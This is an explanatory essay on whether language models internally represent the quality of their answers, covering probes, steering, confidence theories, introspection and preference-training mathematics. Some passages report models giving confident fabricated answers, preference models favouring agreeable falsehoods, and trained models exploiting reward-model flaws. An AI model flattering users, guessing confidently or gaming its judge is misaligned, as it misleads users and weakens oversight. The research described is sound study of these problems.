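# Whether language models can internally represent the quality of their own responses

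## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants run on such models. Some of their answers are wrong, and the wrong ones often read just as well as the right ones. Researchers have therefore looked inside the models to see whether anything there represents the fact that an answer is poor. A reliable signal of that kind could warn users about poor answers that read well.

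Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek gave another title, another university and the year 2005. Llama gave a third title and the year 2007. All three titles and years were wrong, as the dissertation dates from 2001. They also asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

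*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) includes an easier question, to which ChatGPT correctly answers that China was the largest producer of rice in 2020. If one model gave both this answer and the dissertation answer, a reader who knew neither subject could not tell which to trust, because both are short, specific and grammatical. What, if anything, differs inside the model between the two cases, and what does the difference represent?

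### Four things a signal might track

"Poor" is an ambiguous word, and an internal signal that separated the two answers might track any of four things.

| Target | What the signal would stand for | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the answer is true | The facts |
| Confidence | How likely the model takes the answer to be correct | The model |
| Expected success | The chance that the present course will reach its goal | How the attempt turns out |
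| Predicted approval | The score a judge would give the answer | The judge |

A model can be confident in a wrong answer or uncertain about a correct one. *HACK* (2025) classifies wrong answers by how certain the model was and whether it had the knowledge to answer correctly. Among the errors models made despite having that knowledge, between 9% and 43% came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. One common measure is the probability that the model gives to its answer. Another is semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers to the same question agree in meaning. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports false answers that look certain on both measures. Many correct answers in *HACK* came with low certainty. A signal that represented only uncertainty would therefore miss the confident errors and wrongly flag correct answers that the model was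 unsure of.

Researchers at Anthropic distinguished two kinds of confidence. One is the probability that a particular proposed answer is true. The other is the probability that the model knows the answer, which requires no proposed answer. The confidence a model reports may differ from both. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models answered a question, reported their confidence and later chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. The reported confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted correctness.

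Expected success concerns work that is still under way. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) defines the value of a model's current trajectory as the likelihood that its ongoing strategy will achieve its goals. Every line of an unfinished proof may be true even though the method will fail, and a proof with a false line may still succeed if the model notices the error and goes back. Some goals do not involve truth at all. The paper uses a guessing game in which a model rewrites a paragraph to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and the result can meet that rule whether or not its contents are true.

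Predicted approval depends on the judge. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and compared replies that corrected the user with replies that convincingly agreed. They scored the replies with the preference model behind Claude 2, a network trained partly on human choices to predict which answers people prefer. The agreeable falsehood scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still won 45% of the time. The test was unusually severe because the researchers had picked each agreeable reply as the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

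Flattery is only part of what judges reward. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines three collections of human choices and finds only a slight average preference for validating replies, which was often largest where agreement was appropriate. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) responded to other surface features, giving credit for dense answers with many references even when the references were of doubtful quality. Some choices are close to arbitrary. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied votes from LMArena, a website where users compare two models' answers side by side. When the prompt was a bare greeting such as "hi there", the two replies often barely differed, yet users picked a winner 79% of the time.

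Engineers already build separate predictors for several of these quantities, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares. A reward model scores the quality of a whole answer, usually according to human preferences. An outcome reward model estimates, at each point in an answer, the probability that the answer will end up correct. A process reward model grades individual reasoning steps, and Lambert notes that a step can earn a good grade even if the solution is not on the right path. A value function estimates how much reward is still to come. People chose what each of these models predicts and trained it to do so. Whether an ordinary language model forms anything similar without such training is a separate question.

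### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of processing stages called layers. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state, so the model produces a grid of hidden states with one column per token and one row per layer.

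Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds something to the hidden state it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update, leaving out some rescaling, as

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output.

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the information at each position separately, often retrieving stored facts. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so information from an early layer can persist until a later layer uses it. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the latest position into a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

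Attention lets each position in a text draw on itself and earlier positions, but not later ones. This restriction is there because the model is trained to predict the next token at every position at once. If a position had access to later positions, the model could copy the next token instead of predicting it.

This restriction determines where a self-assessment could appear. At the last token of the question, no answer exists yet, so the hidden state can hold a forecast based on how similar questions usually go, but not an assessment of the particular words that will follow. Even the position that produces a token holds only the probabilities for it, because the program picks the token afterwards and feeds it in at the next position. At the last token of the answer, the hidden state can draw on everything the model has written. Researchers therefore take many of their readings at these two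 tokens. *Shared Doubt* (2026) uses both, treating the last question token as a record of confidence at the start of generation and the last answer token as a possible record of confidence in the finished response.

A later verdict cannot change the earlier hidden states, but it can affect what the model writes next. For example, the model may retract an answer it has just given.

### How a model learns to answer

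Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts a model's weights to make each actual next token in an enormous body of text more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of a large Llama base model asked to complete "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush, then continued with governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar year 2009. A model with further training gave the name and the dates of both terms in office, then stopped.

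Pretraining optimizes a model to match its training text closely, so truth matters only as far as the text reflects it. Kalai and colleagues show that a model would give some false answers even if the text contained no errors, because arbitrary facts such as birthdays have no pattern to learn. They predict that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

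Developers then teach the model to respond in the form of an assistant, usually by further next-token training on good example answers. Preference training follows, and in its standard form it has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. People, or another model acting as judge, compare the answers and mark which is better.
3. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, so that it gives the preferred answer a higher score than the rejected one.
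4. The model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In step 3, only the difference between two scores is meaningful. In the usual formulation, a 2-point lead means there is about an 88% chance that a judge would prefer the higher-scoring answer. In step 4, developers also penalise the model for drifting too far from an earlier, frozen copy, because a reward model measures what people want imperfectly and the model being trained can learn to exploit its flaws. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

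The judge in step 2 may be unable to check the facts. A rater without access to a library could easily mark an invented dissertation title as more helpful than an honest "I don't know". For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the judge with an automatic check of the final answer, so the standard becomes correctness. When experimenters say that training improved "quality", they may mean that judges rated the responses higher or that more of the answers were correct.

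The way tests are scored also encourages fluent errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing is the best policy. A model optimized to do well on such tests will tend to give a definite answer whether or not its hidden states represent doubt, so the confident tone of the dissertation answers does not settle whether the model can internally represent their quality.

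### Probes and AUROC

A probe is a small model that predicts a property from a language model's hidden states. To build one for correctness, a researcher might have a language model answer 1,000 questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and save the hidden state at the last token of each answer. The researcher then fits the probe on 800 of these cases and tests it on the other 200. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far a state lies along that direction.

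Researchers often measure how well such a score works by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers the scores 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct answer scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

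AUROC measures only ranking, so halving all five scores would leave it at 0.83, although the halved scores would be poor probability estimates. AUROC is also less misleading than accuracy when most answers are correct. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a probe that calls every answer correct is right 90% of the time, but its AUROC is 0.5.

A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it. A mechanic can judge an engine's speed from its sound, though the sound plays no part in running the engine. The probe may also succeed by learning to infer the property itself. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, records the common view that this risk is greater with complex probes than with linear ones, because a complex probe may infer features that the network never uses. Barez and colleagues recommend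 simple probes and a control with random labels. If a probe reaches 80% on the real labels and 75% on random ones, most of its success reflects its own capacity to fit patterns. A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that the probe cannot detect.

### Steering

To find out whether a direction matters to the model, researchers change the hidden states and watch what happens. In steering, they add a chosen vector while the model is running:

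steered state = original state + strength × steering vector.

The vector can come from a probe's weights or from the difference between two average hidden states. If hidden states average (3, 1) in confident answers and (1, 2) in hesitant ones, subtracting the second from the first gives (2, −1), and adding this vector moves a hidden state in the direction of the confident answers. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

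If the push consistently changes behaviour, for instance by making the model stop checking its work, that is evidence that the direction affects the behaviour, but weaker evidence about what the direction represents. Barez and colleagues warn that one vector may alter several features or produce the expected behaviour through an unintended mechanism, and that a vector found on one task or model may fail on another. A push towards "confident", for example, might only make the prose more assertive.

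Researchers can also remove a direction by subtracting whatever part of the hidden state lies along it. If performance then falls, the model probably relied on something they removed. If performance doesn't change, the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

### The kinds of evidence

Theories of learning and action give reasons to expect that a model will assess its own responses, or to doubt that training would teach it to, and experiments can test these predictions. Some experimenters train probes to predict whether an answer is correct or how a judge would rate it. Others ask the model about its answer and compare its report with its probabilities or hidden states. This comparison can expose a report that merely sounds right. Steering experiments alter a supposed internal estimate of success and test whether the model then behaves differently.

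Other experiments compare models before and after training, which helps show where a signal comes from. If a probe already finds the signal in the base model, preference training cannot have created it, though that training may have changed how the model uses it.

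## What a model would need in order to represent a poor answer

A probe can show that a model's hidden states differ between good and poor answers, but that alone does not make the difference a representation of quality. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives the example of a bimetallic strip, which bends as it warms. The bend varies with temperature, but calling it a representation adds little unless some system uses it as a stand-in for temperature. Philosophers disagree about whether a representation gets its content from the information it carries, its function, its structure or the way later processes use it. The five conditions below draw on these accounts, and experiments can test each one.

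### Five conditions

The model's hidden state has to vary with quality, by some stated standard, and not just with something correlated with it. If a model's wrong answers are mostly about obscure people, a hidden state that encodes only how rare a name is will separate right answers from wrong ones quite well. A fair test would include wrong answers about famous people and right answers about obscure ones.

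Singh and colleagues found a similar confound in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. Models received a claim that contradicted a fact they had learned, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and then predicted how strongly their own hidden states had favoured the learned fact, on a scale of three levels. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Singh and colleagues trained a linear probe on only the input vectors for the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and it scored 50% and 57%. The probe could predict the labels without access to the hidden states they came from, perhaps because the vectors indicate how often each name occurs in text.

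The state also has to be about the particular answer, because question difficulty can easily be mistaken for answer quality. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 30 of 100 hard ones. A state that encodes only whether a question is easy or hard would predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.81, counting ties as half, even though it contains no information about the answers. Among the hard questions alone, its AUROC would be 0.5, which is chance. A more direct test is to compare the model's states after right and wrong answers to the same question.

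How widely an internal state should generalise depends on what it is supposed to represent. A state that represents "this answer is wrong" should respond to both a wrong sum and a false date, while one that represents "this sum is wrong" need not respond to the date. If a probe trained on trivia fails on arithmetic, that is evidence against a general representation of wrong answers, but the model may still represent errors in trivia.

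Later computation has to use the state as information about the answer, for example to hedge, retract the answer or report lower confidence. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports positions where a probe could predict the model's verdict on its answer but interventions had no effect, so they fail this condition. Some philosophers would still call such a state a representation because it carries the information. The stricter definition is more useful here because almost anything a probe can read would meet the looser one.

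Finally, the model may or may not treat the answer as its own. If a teacher pasted in the invented dissertation title as a student's work to mark, the same internal state might represent the error. That state would represent answer quality, which is enough for many purposes. Showing that the model represents something like "I answered badly" would also require evidence that it can tell its own outputs from other text.

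In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as Claude Opus 4.1's response. In the next turn, the model described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also added a vector for "bread" to the activations before that word, the model described it as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text. However, the experiment tested authorship, not quality, and Lindsey calls the tested models' introspective abilities highly unreliable.

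### First-order and second-order confidence

The probability that a model assigns to its answer already varies with correctness, concerns that answer and could affect what the model does next. Whether it could ever reveal a mistake is a separate question. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares three models of confidence to address the equivalent question about people.

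In the basic set-up, a person decides whether something is moving left (d = −1) or right (d = 1). They receive noisy evidence X, drawn from a normal distribution with mean d and variance σ², and respond "right" if X is above zero and "left" otherwise. Confidence is the probability that the response was correct.

In the first-order model, the same evidence drives both the response and the confidence. If the two directions are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

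P(right | X) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2X/σ²)).

With σ = 1 and X = 0.5, the person responds "right" with a confidence of 0.73. As X falls towards zero, confidence falls towards 0.5. Once X drops below zero, the person responds "left" instead, and confidence in that response rises from 0.5 as X falls further. Confidence never drops below 0.5, so the person can be unsure of a response but can never think the other one is more likely to be correct.

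In the postdecisional model, more evidence arrives after the response, and confidence depends on the total. If the first sample is 0.3, the person responds "right". If the next is −1, the total falls to −0.7 and the same formula gives "right" a probability of 0.20, so the person has detected a probable error.

In the second-order model, the response and the confidence draw on two different samples, X_act and X_conf, which can have different amounts of noise and a correlation ρ. The person judging confidence has no direct access to X_act and must work from X_conf and the response, a:

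P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(d | X_conf) × P(a | X_conf, d).

Say the samples are uncorrelated, both have σ = 1, the response was "right" and X_conf is −1. Based on X_conf alone, "right" has a probability of 0.12. But someone with this much noise responds correctly 84% of the time, so the response is also evidence, and it raises the probability to 0.42. That is still below 0.5, so the person concludes that the response was probably wrong. Fleming and Daw note that the computation is the same as for judging someone else's decision, so a person can catch an error without treating the decision as their own.

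The benefit depends on the two samples being partly independent. In the simulations, raising the correlation between them (ρ) made the system worse at telling its correct responses from its errors, even though X_conf remained equally precise. With ρ = 1 and equal noise, the second-order model becomes the first-order one and detects no errors.

All three models predict that, as the stimulus gets stronger, average confidence rises on correct trials and falls on errors. A language model that tends to assign lower probabilities to its wrong answers may therefore be entirely first-order.

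Kumaran and colleagues apply the distinction to language models, taking the probabilities of the answer's tokens as the first-order signal. They consider greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most probable next token. Suppose a model is about to name the capital of Australia in a single token, and it assigns 0.45 to Sydney, 0.35 to Canberra and 0.20 to Melbourne, so the program picks Sydney. If these probabilities are the only signal, no alternative scores higher than Sydney, and the model has no basis for concluding that it should have answered differently. It could still hedge because Sydney's probability is below 0.5, but the same probabilities would produce the same hedge if Sydney were the capital.

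The argument holds strictly only for a single token chosen by greedy decoding. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it can miss an answer of several tokens that has a higher overall probability. A program that instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities will sometimes produce Melbourne even though another answer is more probable.

A second-order signal could reveal the error even under greedy decoding. Kumaran and colleagues compare the difference between first-order and second-order signals to the difference between recall and recognition. A person who fails to recall that Canberra is Australia's capital may still recognise that Sydney is not when they see it written down. Recall and recognition use the same knowledge in different ways, so they are only partly independent. If the model had learned from its training text that Sydney was the capital,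 both would probably fail.

### When an evaluation can occur

A model can recognize a poor answer only after it has produced one, so its internal state at the end of the question can only predict how good the answer will be. If the program picks tokens at random, the same state can lead to a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

Midway through a response, a model's internal state can represent both an evaluation of the text so far and a prediction of how the rest will go. The evaluation can still change the answer, for instance by leading the model to abandon a method that isn't working.

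The hidden state at an answer's last token can encode an evaluation of the whole answer, but it also has to represent the token itself, so a probe may pick up the answer instead of an evaluation of it. Kumaran and colleagues regard the next position, often a line break, as a cleaner place to look. This position also comes before any request to check the answer, so an evaluation found there cannot be a reaction to the request.

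Experiments suggest that people evaluate their own decisions better after responding. The second-order model predicts this because the response is extra evidence, while the first-order model does not. In an anagram experiment that Fleming and Daw reanalysed, people who rated their confidence after deciding were better at separating correct decisions from errors than people who rated it beforehand. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports a similar improvement in two further experiments. The second-order model also predicts that responding lowers overall confidence, but the evidence for this is weaker. Confidence dropped in only one of the two later experiments, and the drop in the anagram experiment was not statistically significant.

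### Evaluation, action and feeling

A state can affect behaviour without being an evaluation. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin considers two conditions for evaluation. The input condition is that the state tracks how good or bad something is. The output condition is that the state motivates actions that imply a stance towards that thing, such as continuing or stopping an action, or approaching or avoiding a stimulus.

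As a contrast, Butlin describes someone conditioned to turn left at a certain junction. Reaching the junction causes the turn, but turning left doesn't imply a stance for or against the junction. A language model might similarly contain a state that responds to poor answers and makes the model add a cheerful closing line. Unlike retracting the answer, adding this line would not imply a stance towards the answer.

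Two game-playing systems help clarify the output condition. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, has a value network that estimates how good possible future positions are. These estimates affect how likely AlphaGo is to make moves that lead to those positions. A deep Q-network (DQN) produces a value for each available action, and the program normally takes the action with the highest value. Butlin likens these action values to feelings of motivation because they result from the whole process of evaluating actions. AlphaGo's estimates are instead inputs to further processing, and Butlin tentatively suggests that being such an input is another requirement.

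Token probabilities resemble the DQN's action values because the program picks a token directly from them. An internal state that follows the answer and affects whether the model retracts it would be more like AlphaGo's estimate of a position.

The rewards used in training are not evaluations inside the model. A reward normally arrives after the model has processed an input, so it cannot affect that processing. AlphaGo's value network, by contrast, evaluates positions during play without any reward signal.

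Language models may contain evaluative states too. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two models' hidden states to predict which of two tasks each model would choose. The direction they found still tracked the models' preferences when different prompts changed those preferences. In a research report on the project, *models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, steering had a weak but statistically significant effect. However, wanting to do a task is different from judging the result. The value axis, which tracks the expected success of work under way, is a closer candidate for a self-assessment.

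Butlin is interested in experiences that feel good or bad, but treats consciousness as a requirement separate from these conditions. A model could represent an answer as poor, and revise it for that reason, without feeling anything.

### Is self-monitoring introspection?

A model that says its answer is poor may seem to be introspecting. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report.

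Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini cannot do, and they attributed it to imitation of human writers. In a second case, Gemini inferred its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens and that it cannot access directly. At a low temperature, it wrote a plain factual sentence about elephants and inferred from the sentence that the temperature was low. At a high temperature, it wrote a strange sentence and inferred that the temperature was high. Comșa and Shanahan do count this second case as minimal introspection, though presumably without conscious experience, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence led to the report.

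Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that the definition of introspection is too broad. Someone who wakes up and is shown a thermometer reading taken while they slept can correctly report a fever, but this is not introspection. Song and colleagues require a process that is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same or less computation. In their tests, models that had to write a "crazy" sentence nearly always reported a high sampling temperature, whatever the actual setting. The models were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's.

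In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that the lightweight account describes only functional self-monitoring, which many systems do without introspecting. For example, a network of smart thermostats can monitor each room, adjust the heating and send the readings to a phone. She argues that even if thermostats have no mental states to monitor, the same mechanism could operate in a system that has them, so the account does not explain what makes some monitoring introspective. She also argues that models lack a persisting subject, and that their reports rest on public text from which anyone could draw the same conclusion.

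Lindsey counts a model's report about its own state as introspection only if the report is accurate, depends causally on that state, and derives from an internal representation of it. Reports that the model could infer from its own earlier output don't qualify. Lindsey tested models by adding a vector for a concept to their activations and asking whether they noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments did not directly demonstrate an internal representation of the state.

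Singh and colleagues suspect that models in such tests detect only that something is unusual. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but filled the prompt with claims that the model was obsessed with some topic. Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 49% of these trials, compared with 11% of those with a real injection. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed, but cites a supporting experiment in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour.

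Much of this dispute doesn't need to be settled to determine whether a model can represent the quality of its answers. A model that rereads its answer and finds a mistake has represented the answer as poor, even if any other model could have found it from the same text. Privileged access matters for the further claim that a model's hidden states contain information about its answer that an outside reader would miss. Song and colleagues point out that without this advantage, asking a model about itself is no different in practice from using an external evaluator.

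### A checklist for the experiments

| Condition | Test | What it is needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Varies with quality | The state separates good answers from poor ones even when length, topic and similar cues match | Any representation of quality |
| Concerns this answer | The state differs between good and poor answers to the same question | Any representation of an answer's quality |
| Affects later computation | Changing the state changes hedging, revision or reported confidence | Representation in the stricter sense, beyond carrying information |
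| Generalises | A probe works on tasks outside its training data | Claims about quality across those tasks |
| Can disagree with the answer | The state predicts errors that the answer's probability does not | Second-order error detection |
| Treats the answer as the model's own | The state or report depends on who wrote the answer, with the text held fixed | Claims that the model represents its own failure |

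## What preference training does and does not reward

Preference training makes good answers more likely, but the mathematics of the common training methods doesn't require a model to learn to recognise poor answers in order to avoid them. These methods change a model according to what it writes, and mostly according to how each answer compares with other answers to the same prompt. A model can improve by that measure without internally representing how good its answer is.

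### How a reward changes the weights

In reinforcement learning, researchers call the model in training the policy and write it as π. The probability that it gives answer y to prompt x is π(y | x), the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The simplest training rule, the policy gradient, is

new weights = old weights + η × A × ∇ log π(y | x).

The gradient, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the log-probability of the answer fastest. The learning rate η is a small constant. The advantage A is the reward minus a baseline, which is usually an estimate of the average reward for that prompt. The update makes the answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

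Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers Sydney with probability 0.6 and Canberra with probability 0.4. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average reward is 0.4. If the program picks Sydney, the advantage is 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. For simplicity, suppose also that the model's only weights are the two scores it converts into probabilities. The gradient of Sydney's log probability is +0.4 for Sydney's score and −0.4 for Canberra's. With a learning rate of 1, the update lowers Sydney's score by 0.16 and raises Canberra's by 0.16, and the probability of Sydney falls to 0.52.

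The reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier, so the model never receives the −0.4 as an input. Butlin describes an exception called algorithm distillation, in which a transformer's input includes past rewards along with past observations and actions, so a reward can affect what the model does next. A user who replies "that's wrong" also puts an evaluation into the model's input, but standard preference training on single answers does not.

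A network could still learn to predict a number that it never receives. For example, the training program computes the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, outside the network. The essay *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI*, which applies the theory of self-evidencing to language models, argues that the network could nevertheless develop internal features that predict the loss. Whether preference training favours such a prediction depends on whether it would help the model earn more reward.

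One reason for doubt is that the baseline removes most of the information about absolute quality. This is easiest to see in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the program scores each answer against the rest of its group. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) gives the formula as

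advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

In a group of two answers (real groups are larger), rewards of 0.9 and 0.7 give advantages of +1 and −1. Rewards of 0.3 and 0.1 give the same advantages, so the update treats the better of two poor answers exactly like the better of two good ones. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the model learns no more from a question it always gets wrong than from one it always gets right.

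### What DPO computes

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward, but Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that it pursues the same goal as reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the model. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

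Here π_ref is the frozen copy, β sets the strength of the penalty, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Each β log term is one answer's "implicit reward". It is positive if training has made that answer more probable than it was under the frozen copy, and negative if less probable.

If β = 0.1 and the log-probability ratios are +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one, the preferred answer is 7.4 times as probable as under the frozen copy, and the rejected answer is about a twentieth as probable. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the gap is 0.5. Since σ(0.5) = 0.62, the formula gives a 62% chance that a judge would prefer the first answer. The loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47.

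The next update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight proportional to 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. If the gap had been −0.5, with the rejected answer ahead, the weight would have been 0.62. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

The training code obtains all these figures by running both networks on both answers and adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens. The model in training has no access to the frozen copy's probabilities, and while it processes one answer it has no access to the other. It therefore doesn't need an internal state that represents 0.2, 0.5 or 0.62. Anyone who has both networks can calculate a reward from their output probabilities, whatever the hidden states contain. This is the result that the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", describes.

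The implicit reward would also not be a good measure of absolute quality. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, so subtracting 10 from the reward of every answer to one question changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. Even if every answer to a question is terrible, at least one has an implicit reward of zero or more. If all the rewards were negative, every answer would be less probable than it was under the frozen copy, and the probabilities would add up to less than 1.

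An ordinary reward model has a similar limitation, because developers fit it to comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier projects also shifted the scores to average zero for each prompt. After that shift, a score of −1 means an answer is worse than average for its prompt, but it could still be a good answer if the prompt is easy.

### Choosing the better of two poor answers

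The same cancellation appears in a standard result about ideal policies. Let Q(a) be the expected reward after action a, where an action could be a token or a whole answer. Suppose training maximises the expected reward plus a bonus for keeping the choice random:

Σ π(a) Q(a) − τ Σ π(a) log π(a).

The temperature τ sets the size of the bonus. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot raise the total, so Q(a) − τ log π(a) must be equal for all actions. Call this shared quantity V. Rearranging gives

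log π(a) = (Q(a) − V) / τ.

The probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes V as τ log Σ exp(Q(a) / τ). It is also the maximum of the total above, so it measures how good the situation is, counting the bonus for randomness. With τ = 0.1, two pairs of answers give these results:

| | Q of first answer | Q of second answer | V | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good answers | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.913 | 0.88, 0.12 |
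| Two poor answers | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.313 | 0.88, 0.12 |

The two action values and V are all 0.6 lower in the second row, so the differences between them are the same, and so is the policy. A model that gives the first answer 88% of the time in both situations behaves optimally in both, and it does not need to represent that both answers in the second row are poor.

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) start from the same equation but suggest, more hopefully, that a capable policy may implicitly encode information about value. They then looked for "value neurons" that carry this information. They offer the equation as motivation, not proof. It establishes only that the policy determines the difference between Q and V, which does not fix either quantity on its own.

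Applying the equation to each token of a long answer gives a little more information. If the only reward comes at the end, the Q of writing a token is the V of the text with that token added. Each token's log-probability then reflects how much V changes when the model writes it. An ideal policy's probabilities would therefore show how V changed during the answer but not its starting value, so a hopeless problem and an easy one could produce the same probabilities.

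A network could still represent quality. It might work out 0.3 and 0.1 separately and then compare them, which could be easier than learning the differences directly if it has to rank answers to millions of different questions. But good choices between answers are not evidence that the network does this.

The absolute level of reward also matters when one option has a fixed reward. Suppose the model can say "I don't know" for a reward of 0.5. With τ = 0.1, the best policy says it 1.6% of the time when the other answers are worth 0.9 and 0.7, and 87% of the time when they are worth 0.3 and 0.1. To follow this policy, the model has to distinguish the two situations. If "I don't know" earns nothing, as in most of the tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, the best policy says it only 4% of the time even when the other answers are worth 0.3 and 0.1. Rewarding honest abstention would therefore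 create pressure to represent expected success. But the model decides whether to abstain before it answers, so it could learn to forecast success from the question without learning to evaluate its finished answer.

### The argument from selection advantage

There is also a more direct argument that preference training would not produce self-assessment. Training strengthens an internal feature only if it helps earn reward. In single-turn training, the model receives a prompt, writes one response and gets a score. The model could recognise the whole response as bad only after finishing it, when it could no longer improve it. A feature that represents "I replied badly" would therefore not help earn reward, so training would not strengthen it.

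A policy gradient update changes the weights only through their effect on the probabilities of the tokens in the response. A hidden state at a position after the last token affects none of those probabilities, so training does not directly shape what that state represents. At the last word of the answer, however, the model must still choose whether to end the response or continue. If it can add "Actually, that's wrong" and then earn a higher score, training can reward evaluating the answer at that position. It may not if judges dislike visible corrections or the answer has to be short.

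A second part of the argument is that reinforcement learning from human feedback can be as short as a few hundred updates, which may be too few to build a feature as sophisticated as an assessment of the model's own answers. This part is weaker, because an update can draw on many answers at once and larger models may need fewer updates to acquire a feature. It also assumes that training has to build the feature from nothing. If pretraining has already produced a representation of poor answers, preference training would only need to connect it to the model's behaviour, which might take far fewer updates.

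Even if both parts are right, they apply only to unprompted self-assessment. A model that has just given a bad answer may still recognise it as bad when the user asks "Was that right?". Its pretraining text includes many corrections, reviews and marked exercises, and it can apply what it learned from them to its own answers. The lack of a selection advantage would explain why the model didn't evaluate its answer until the user asked.

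### When noticing an error pays

The argument is weaker when the model can act on its own evaluation before it is scored. Current models often write long chains of reasoning before their final answer, and developers reward them only if that answer is correct. Suppose a model's first attempt is correct on 60 of 100 problems. It then checks its work and redoes any attempt that looks wrong, and half of the redone attempts are correct.

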